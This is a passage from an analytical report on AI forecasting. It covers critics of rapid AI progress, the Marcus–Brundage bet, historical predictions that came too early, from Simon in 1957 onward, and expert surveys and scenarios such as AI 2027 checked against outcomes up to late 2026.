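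LeCun's argument has changed little since he left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company that builds world models and raised about $1 billion in March 2026. If he is right about language models, progress could stall for a time, especially in physical work, where the roboticist Rodney Brooks has similar doubts about dexterity. But LeCun expects world models to succeed where language models fail, and if they do so before 2036, the forecast could still come true.

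### Marcus on unreliable generalization

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks are limited by how they generalize. They do well on cases that resemble their training examples but can fail badly on cases that differ in ways a person would hardly notice. Someone who understands multiplication can multiply numbers of any length. Early language models could multiply two-digit numbers but often failed with ten-digit ones, which suggested that they had learned patterns in the examples rather than the rule. Marcus traces hallucinations, which are confident false statements, to the same weakness. He expects more data and computing power to reduce such failures but not eliminate them.

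On this basis, he urged companies in autumn 2025 to move from general-purpose models to specialized tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He cited an MIT finding that 95% of companies running AI pilots saw little or no return. Understanding AI found that the figure applied to custom-built business tools, while pilots with general models such as ChatGPT led to successful use 40% of the time. The study therefore gives little support to his advice, although custom office software is very different from AlphaFold.

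The results of 2026 count against the broadest form of his argument. No training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the model must have contributed something not in its examples. But the repeated runs in Rabanser and colleagues' study support the narrower claim that such systems remain erratic.

Marcus can also answer successes of this kind by pointing out that he has long wanted developers to combine neural networks with symbolic software, meaning programs that follow explicit rules. In 2025 he claimed vindication when models began to solve problems by writing and running code. Lean is also symbolic, so he could fairly claim some credit for the proof. But teaching a language model to use symbolic tools is a much smaller change of method than the one he used to call for.

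### Chollet and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, distinguishes skill from intelligence. A program can become excellent at chess through a huge amount of practice and still be unable to learn checkers. His 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its experience and built-in knowledge into skill at new tasks. By this definition, a high score is little evidence of intelligence unless we know how much practice it took.

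He designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this efficiency. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. Most people find the puzzles easy, and memorizing old ones helps little because each puzzle has its own rule.

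| Test | Released | What it adds | Early scores of AI models | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Grid puzzles with a new rule each time | About 5% as late as early 2024 | 76% in December 2024, or 88% with far more computing power (OpenAI's o3) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Several rules that interact | Below 5% | 85% in February 2026 (Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Small games without instructions, in which the number of moves counts | Below 1% | |

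Chollet had expected models trained mainly to predict text to do badly on ARC-AGI, and for five years they did. When o3 passed the first version, he called it a genuine breakthrough because it could adapt to puzzles it had not seen. He attributed this to o3 searching through possible lines of reasoning while it worked on a puzzle, which earlier language models did not do. He then released a harder test. This was consistent with his earlier position, since he had never said that passing ARC-AGI would amount to human-level intelligence. He intends to keep writing tests that are easy for people and hard for AI until he can't think of any more.

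The scores do not suggest that the method is reaching its limit. The first version of ARC-AGI lasted about five years and the second less than one, so the launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 are poor evidence about what models could do by December 2026. They do show that models which had nearly mastered one kind of new puzzle could barely solve another, which is the difference between skill and intelligence that Chollet has in mind.

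More recently, he has argued that AI can't work unsupervised or do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end (quoted in Thompson, 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). This is a harder test than the puzzles, since a system that did 95% of a translator's work would still fail. The claim describes AI in May 2026, so it is compatible with rapid growth afterwards. If it were still true in, say, 2031, it would be a strong argument against the middle version.

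### Gebru and Bender on hype

Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender question the evidence of AI progress in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, an essay published in MIT Technology Review on 22 September 2026. The essay covers a series of announcements that began in April, when Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Mythos found software flaws better than most security experts. Several companies then disclosed hacking incidents that involved their models, and Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a breakthrough in mathematics. According to the introduction in the magazine's Japanese edition, Gebru and Bender argue that the hacking resulted from poor security and that the mathematics proved less original than it first appeared when experts examined it.

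They also object to phrases such as "superintelligence" and "rogue models", which they say make software sound superhuman and help its makers avoid answering for their own actions. The Turkish news site Bianet, which translated the essay as *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), highlights this point. The objection is a good reason to ask who set up a test and who left a system exposed, but it doesn't show how capable the software is, since a company can be careless with a weak model or a strong one.

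The essay may imply that impressive claims will prove weaker when independent experts check them. Two months later, this prediction failed in the most important case so far, when mathematicians checked the Riemann proof within a day and confirmed it. The episode still supports the essay's advice, because the independent checks gave outsiders a reason to believe Anthropic. Gebru had restated the broader case shortly before, in an interview on 5 November. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, introduces the interview by asking whether talk of superintelligence is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

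Bender (2026) raises a more basic objection to forecasts of this kind, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of present or near-future technologies. If so, "AI will improve" has no clear meaning. Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting whether any software, whatever it is called, will be able to do a particular task, such as the yearly audit of a large company.

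### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Marcus agreed to a forecast of this kind in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage's side is worth taking only if you think he has more than about a 91% chance of winning. Marcus asks readers not to infer his own beliefs from the odds.

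A panel of judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of effort. Developers can't use a completely separate system for each of the ten tasks, though they may tailor a system to some degree. None of the tasks is physical, so the bet can't settle the strong version of the forecast.

The panel has not yet ruled on any task. The last column below is an estimate of how each stood in December 2026.

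| Task | Evidence and remaining difficulty | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Must summarize it without inventing anything | Close |
| Answer questions about a new novel | jessicata thought AI could perhaps do this by the end of 2025 | Probably met |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality | Every fact must rest on a reliable source | Close |
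| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Models scored below 1% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 | Uncertain |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Software can look up every citation, but persuasiveness is a matter of judgment | Close |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Agents now write far longer programs, but "reliably" and "bug-free" are strict terms | Close |
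| Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help | No automatic score exists for literary quality | Doubtful |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | The same | Doubtful |
| Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help | The Riemann proof is of comparable rank, but Alpöge guided the work | Disputed |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | The Riemann proof shows the scale AI can handle, but the test is 20 papers out of 20, from different fields | Probably met |

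Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and jessicata graded this correct. In January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave him an 83% chance of winning the whole bet, according to *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The outcome now looks more open. Even if AI manages all of the first six tasks, Brundage needs two of the last four. The proof-checking task is probably one of them, and scientific discovery is the easiest candidate for the other. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and how much human guidance to allow. If AI found an equally important proof in 2027 without human guidance, they would only have to decide whether mathematics counts.

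Marcus would still win if AI managed seven tasks. But AI could do perhaps one at the end of 2025, and going from one to seven in two years would be hard to call stalled progress.

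## Predictions that came too early, from 1957 to 2025

People have made predictions about AI with deadlines since the field began. On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave the banquet speech at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America. He and his co-author, Allen Newell, had recently helped write one of the first AI programs, which searched for proofs of logic theorems. In the speech, printed as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they predicted that four things would happen within ten years.

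### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording of the one about psychology.

| Prediction for 1967 | Direction | Year met | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer will be the world's chess champion | Right | 1997, 30 years late | Met in one match: IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ |
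| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Right | 1996 for a new theorem (the Robbins conjecture in algebra), 2026 for one of undoubted importance | People had posed both problems, and a person guided the 2026 proof |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Right | Disputed | Simon's evidence falls short of the wording |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about such programs | Partly right | Not met | Such theories became common, but never the majority |

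Simon judged his predictions more generously. In Stewart's *Herbert A. Simon* (1994), an interview for the magazine Omni, he said that all but the chess prediction had come true on time, though one might quibble over the word "most" in the one about psychology. He didn't say which theorem had fulfilled the mathematics prediction. For the music prediction, he said he had played recordings of computer compositions to several professional musicians without telling them what they were hearing, and they had found the music aesthetically interesting. But by that test the prediction had come true before he made it, because he had said in the 1957 speech that a competent judge found a computer's music "aesthetically interesting".

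Simon blamed the failure of his chess prediction on too few people working on the problem. He had thought computer chess so exciting that many more would. Hardware also mattered. Simon wanted programs to play as people do, using rules of thumb to pick out a few promising moves, and he thought grandmasters seldom considered more than 100 possibilities. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. According to Gobet, in *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, the result pleased Simon, but he was disappointed that brute force had achieved it. Still, he did not attribute the win to speed alone. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he and Toshinori Munakata pointed out that Deep Blue had only doubled its speed since losing to Kasparov the year before. With four or five moves worth considering at each turn, that let it look about half a turn further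 ahead. They credited most of its improvement to better chess knowledge.

The mathematician Richard Bellman criticized the speech in March 1958. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) quotes his mock advice to would-be prophets: "Never make negative predictions." A single machine can refute a claim that something is impossible, but someone who said it would happen by 1967 can always say it is late. Simon more or less did so in a 1998 email, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), where he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

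### Forecasts of human-level AI

Simon also predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the prediction to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who checked many early forecasts against their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980, when no machine could clean a hotel room or hold an ordinary conversation.

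Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage describes work that people would keep. Simon based this on comparative advantage. If a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person but digs only twice as fast, it may make sense to use the machine for accounts and leave the digging to people. But this reasoning applies even if machines can do everything, so it doesn't make Simon's claim about their abilities correct. His list of the work people would keep has proved much more accurate. It included handling rough physical surroundings, solving some unfamiliar problems and serving customers face to face.

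The most notorious forecast of the period may be partly invented. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Brad Darrach, who wrote the article, made other errors. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky's own writing is better evidence of what he predicted. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That was also too early, but a generation from 1967 ran to the 1990s, while the deadline in Life was 1978 at the latest.

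In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would drive an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person around 1994, give or take ten years. His date had moved 16 years later in eight years, while Hassabis and the AI Futures Project moved theirs earlier during 2026.

### How widespread the early hype was

Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate it. The best evidence is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. By 2022, only the largest group's forecast had not failed.

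Prominent scientists also disagreed with the optimists in public. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy, another founder of the field, told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Minsky thought an IBM 704 with more memory could possibly match people in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. (A Samsung phone from 2015 is 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.) Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, was unmoved and asked how long he would have to wait. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, suggested that recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer that spread each function over many components. The neural networks behind today's AI spread their functions in much this way, although they run on conventional digital chips.

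Muehlhauser guesses that a week of careful study in the 1960s would have led him to agree with Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI. He admits he can't be sure, because he read the critique knowing how the next 50 years turned out.

### The first AI winter

An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest fall after high expectations go unmet. Machine translation lost funding first. In 1966 a US advisory committee reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect", and the government cancelled its funding for such projects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the British government, which then stopped funding it at all but two universities.

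Researchers had promised general problem solvers but built programs that worked on carefully simplified problems. Lighthill blamed much of this on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. A program with 20 choices at each step has 8,000 sequences to consider after three steps and about ten trillion after ten. A method that works for three steps may therefore be useless for ten, and doubling the computer's speed barely helps.

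Historians disagree about how severe this winter was. Muehlhauser cites Nils Nilsson, who calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". But expectations of human-level AI did fall. The collection of forecasts Muehlhauser used has only three predictions of it that individuals published from 1971 to 1992.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from specialists in a narrow field. One, R1, worked out the parts needed for computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 such systems in use by 1988 and 500 in development. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with their own programs.

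The Japanese project built parallel computers designed for logical reasoning, but few people outside it used them, and ordinary computers improved faster. The project never produced the intelligent machines in its plan. Expert systems lost favor in the late 1980s because each new situation needed more rules, which specialists had to supply by hand and programmers had to keep consistent, and because the systems couldn't learn from their mistakes. R1 worked because configuring an order is a narrow job with clear rules, but companies had assumed that much more of their work was like that.

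The term "AI winter" dates from a 1984 panel where Drew McDermott warned that expectations were too high and might end in disaster. Muehlhauser finds that this second wave of hype was mainly about useful narrow products, so its collapse is weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI.

### Deadlines missed since 2016

Several prominent forecasts from the past decade have passed their deadlines. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marks the forecasts below by Hinton, Altman and Amodei as missed. The scorecard is unsigned and uses two AI models to check its verdicts.

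| Forecaster and date | Wording | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Better at some image readings, not at the whole job |
| Ford, August 2016 | A "fully autonomous" vehicle, in high volume, for ride-hailing or ride-sharing | 2021 | No such service; Ford closed down its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
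| Elon Musk of Tesla, April 2019 | "over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | None; Tesla began a small service in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Agents in use, but little sign of a material change across companies |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Not met across the industry |

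Hinton also said that people should stop training radiologists. The number of US radiologists instead rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. AI Forecast Ledger judges his forecast by this increase, but Hinton's claim was that AI would outperform radiologists, and a headcount only measures whether hospitals replaced them. By 2021 programs could match specialists at reading certain scans, such as screening mammograms. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss the findings with surgeons and carry out procedures. Hinton was partly right about what AI could do, but following his advice would have made the shortage worse.

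Musk's error was almost entirely about what the software could do. Tesla had already sold hundreds of thousands of the cars and planned to turn them into robotaxis with a software update, so it didn't have to wait for factories or buyers. But the software couldn't drive reliably enough without someone watching it. Ford misjudged both its own progress and how quickly anyone could expand a driverless service. A small version of what it had promised was possible by the deadline, since its competitor Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020.

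The two claims from 2025 are harder to judge. Altman said only that the first agents "may" join the workforce, which is nearly impossible to refute. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. By December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, so his forecast was mainly wrong about the date. Simon's chess prediction, by comparison, came true 30 years late.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of forecasts

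In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the 50% date if the forecaster gave probabilities.

The predicted dates often differed by 50 years or more. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories. The first was that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second, that forecasters always predict AI is about 20 years away, fit the predictions better. Of 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert.

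Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had used to identify experts recorded how each forecaster had reached the date. Someone who relied on intuition for one prediction and a calculation for another could be counted as both an expert and a non-expert, as Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil were. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the error in a post with the same title. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 27% of the predictions by AI researchers were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% for people working specifically on AGI and 47% for futurists. The groups are small, but their predictions seem to differ.

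A second conclusion, that recent forecasts probably share the faults of the failed ones, also doesn't follow. Armstrong and Sotala inferred it because the 15 predictions already proved wrong looked much like the whole collection. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that failed forecasts are mostly ones that predicted short timelines, whatever the quality of the rest. By 2012, for example, a forecast made in 1990 could have failed if it said "in 20 years" but not if it said "in 50 years". The forecasts still disagree widely, which is a good reason to distrust any single date.

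### Brooks's seven errors

Brooks, who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory, has tried to explain why such forecasts go wrong. His essay, MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), lists seven errors:

1. People overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The US military nearly cancelled GPS several times in the 1980s, and GPS now helps to synchronize the electrical grid.
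2. They imagine a future technology so unlike anything that exists that nobody can say what its limits are, and no evidence can count against it.
3. They see a machine perform a task and assume it has the wider competence of a person who can do the same task.
4. They take words such as "learn" to mean the same thing for machines as for people.
5. They expect exponential growth to continue. The storage in a $400 iPod grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, which would have meant 160,000 by 2017. The best iPhone that year had 256, because few people needed more.
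6. They picture one new machine arriving in a world that is otherwise unchanged, as films do.
7. They expect factories and vehicles to change as fast as websites. Many factories still run on a type of controller that dates from 1968.

The third error fits the early forecasts of human-level AI well. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the period in which young researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would reveal the core of human thought. Deep Blue mastered chess and could do nothing else. The error also fits the assumption that AI that could read scans would replace radiologists. But it can't explain why mastering chess took 30 years longer than predicted, since Simon and Newell were forecasting the same task that Deep Blue later performed. They misjudged the effort and computing power it would take.

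The seventh error, overlooking slow adoption, explains only some of the missed deadlines. It applies to Ford and to Hinton's advice about training, and probably to Altman's agents, because companies have to reorganize their work before an agent can change what they produce. It doesn't apply to chess or theorems, where one machine has to succeed only once, and Musk's plan largely avoided it. In several of the best-known cases, AI couldn't yet do the task.

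Brooks was too cautious on some points. He called the success of deep learning "an isolated event". He also thought that systems able to label a photo of people playing Frisbee had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee, but later systems could do both.

### Why famous failures mislead

Nobody can work out how often AI forecasts fail from a list of famous failures, because people remember and repeat the most embarrassing ones. Bold forecasts are also more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* attributes this partly to people's tendency to speak up when they think others disagree with them. It estimates that the bias makes the median public forecast earlier by less than a decade, but the gap may have been larger in the early years. In the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used, all six public predictions from before 1980 put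 human-level AI less than 30 years away, whereas the median answer in the 1972 survey was 50 years.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 23 forecasters whose deadlines passed between 1950 and August 2026, and all but one of them had expected AI too soon. Keenable describes the list as a curated sample, and selecting for missed deadlines almost guarantees this result because it tends to leave out people who expected progress to take longer than it did. Someone who said in 2015 that a computer would not beat the best Go players until 2030 was wrong by 14 years, since AlphaGo did so in 2016, but had no missed deadline to list.

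## Predictions that came too late, and the base rate that follows

A fair test of forecasters requires fixing the questions in advance and checking every outcome. One of the longest such tests in AI began in May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to predict when machines would be able to do 32 specific tasks. Ten years later, the predictions look reasonable on average but badly wrong about which tasks were hard.

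### Thirty-two tasks after ten years

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded. Each task went to a random group of at least 24 respondents. Some gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the task would be feasible, and others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the forecast.

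The wording of the question changed the answers greatly. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When the team asked about every occupation instead, the figure was 122 years, even though a machine that can do every task can do every job. The narrow tasks are a better test because people can check them.

Each date below is 2016 plus the median number of years, as in Grace and colleagues. The outcomes are this report's judgments, and "probably" means the evidence comes from similar tasks.

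| Field | Task | Median date | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Translate as well as a fluent amateur, in most popular languages | 2024 | Met by about 2023 |
| Language | Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | Met by about 2023 |
| Software | Write simple algorithms in Python from a specification and examples | 2024 | Met by about 2022 |
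| Mathematics | Do as well as the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | Met by about the end of 2025 |
| Mathematics | Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals without help, and think of the theorems too | 2059 | Partly met: people still choose most of the theorems |
| Vision | Recognize an object in any setting after seeing one labelled picture of it | 2025 | Probably met on time |
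| Vision | Turn a short video of a scene into a realistic one from a very different angle | 2028 | Probably met early |
| Robotics | Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | 2022 | Probably not met: robots fold clothes, but more slowly |
| Robotics | Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions with general-purpose robot hardware | 2024 | Probably not met |
| Robotics | Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets on two legs | 2028 | Probably met early |

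The respondents expected AI to fold laundry 28 years before it succeeded at the Putnam, but it succeeded at the Putnam first. Some areas of robotics did advance quickly. In April 2026 a two-legged robot from the Chinese company Honor ran a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, a faster pace than any person has kept up for 5 km. Running repeats one movement on a fairly predictable surface, while a robot folding laundry has to handle shirts that are each crumpled into a different shape.

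In an earlier check of all 32 tasks, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) judged that AI had achieved ten of them by February 2023. The respondents' answers implied about nine. Levermore also calculated their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.19. If they had made every waiting time 1.5 times longer or shorter, they would have scored 0.26 or 0.27, so they had no strong bias towards early or late dates.

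Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, which gave a score of 0.31. The researchers therefore knew something about which tasks AI would solve first. But by 2023, text and code were already ahead of the forecasts, while games and robotics were behind.

The survey's respondents were least willing to predict the automation of their own work. Their median estimates varied with where they had studied, from 10 to 13 years for truck drivers and from 80 to 124 years for AI researchers. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to replace researchers at a leading company in 2027. If they are even roughly right, the estimate for AI researchers will have been the survey's largest error.

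### A Millennium Prize problem 28 years early

The researchers were slow to revise their dates for individual tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that forecasts for the same 32 tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and forecasts for 11 of them moved later. Over the same period, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). That 13-year change is hard to reconcile with such a small change in the task forecasts.

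In December 2024 another survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, after about 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to The News International's *AI rumors spark frenzy over two Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). In October the company released solutions to hundreds of other open problems. The mathematician Tim Santens had considered one of these results "complete science fiction", according to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November.

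A median date of 2054 leaves only a little room for early success. If the yearly chance were constant and gave a 50% chance of success within 30 years, the chance of success within the first two years would be 1 − 2^(−2/30), or less than 5%.

Other forecasts were closer but still too late. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert in a panel of 339 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The median for 2027 was only 10%, compared with Todd's earlier estimate of 7%.

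Aidan McLau made the best guess, giving a 60% chance in 2024 that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The prediction was false, as jessicata correctly judged, but its date was wrong by less than a year, compared with 28 years for the median researcher's.

### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts about AI with what had happened over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

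| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
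| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect |

On both benchmarks, Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030. AI was not far below that at the end of 2025.

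Forecasts of AI task length for the end of 2026 were nearly met while people were still making them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best model could handle 1.5-hour tasks at 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

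Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd therefore often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued. Todd had also extended low benchmark scores in a straight line, although such scores usually start to rise faster before they level off.

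Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd wrote that most of it would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and it has. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* similarly found that the median economist, AI company employee, policy researcher, accurate forecaster and member of the public each expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and the largest misses were in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. None of the main comparisons involves a robot. Someone who had scored predictions about household robots or driverless cars over the same 18 months might have reached a different conclusion.

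A larger set of forecasts also weakens the claim that almost everyone expected AI progress to be slower than it was. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software (88% predicted, 80.9% actual), and too pessimistic about Cybench, a set of hacking challenges (62% predicted, 82% actual). Their largest error was on the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they predicted would be $16 billion a year and which reached $30.4 billion.

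Most of these people had found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were far from typical, but their forecasts show that an informed group could predict benchmark scores a year ahead without a consistent bias. Those who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, so skill at predicting next year's scores is weak evidence of who is right about when human-level AI will arrive.

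### How AI 2027 has fared

The *AI 2027* scenario is the best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo's latest estimate is that real progress is about 75% as fast as in the scenario, which is within Todd's range of 70–90%. At 75%, events that take 12 months in the scenario take 16 in reality.

Individual results varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-Bench Verified reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario. In September 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's largest AI company. By November, AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario, according to Lifland and colleagues, although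 this finding is based on METR's uncertain estimate for one company.

*AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought most likely, though their median dates were later. Even so, many readers found the scenario extreme, and it was wrong by a modest factor, while the median researcher was wrong by decades about mathematics. The comparison so far covers only the scenario's first 20 months, and the scenario's boldest claims concern 2027.

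### What the 2026 panel expects

In the same spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about much broader automation. Its definition of AGI requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it arrives, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and somewhat less by the end of 2036, though multiplying medians from different questions is only approximate. Lifland and colleagues give a similar milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

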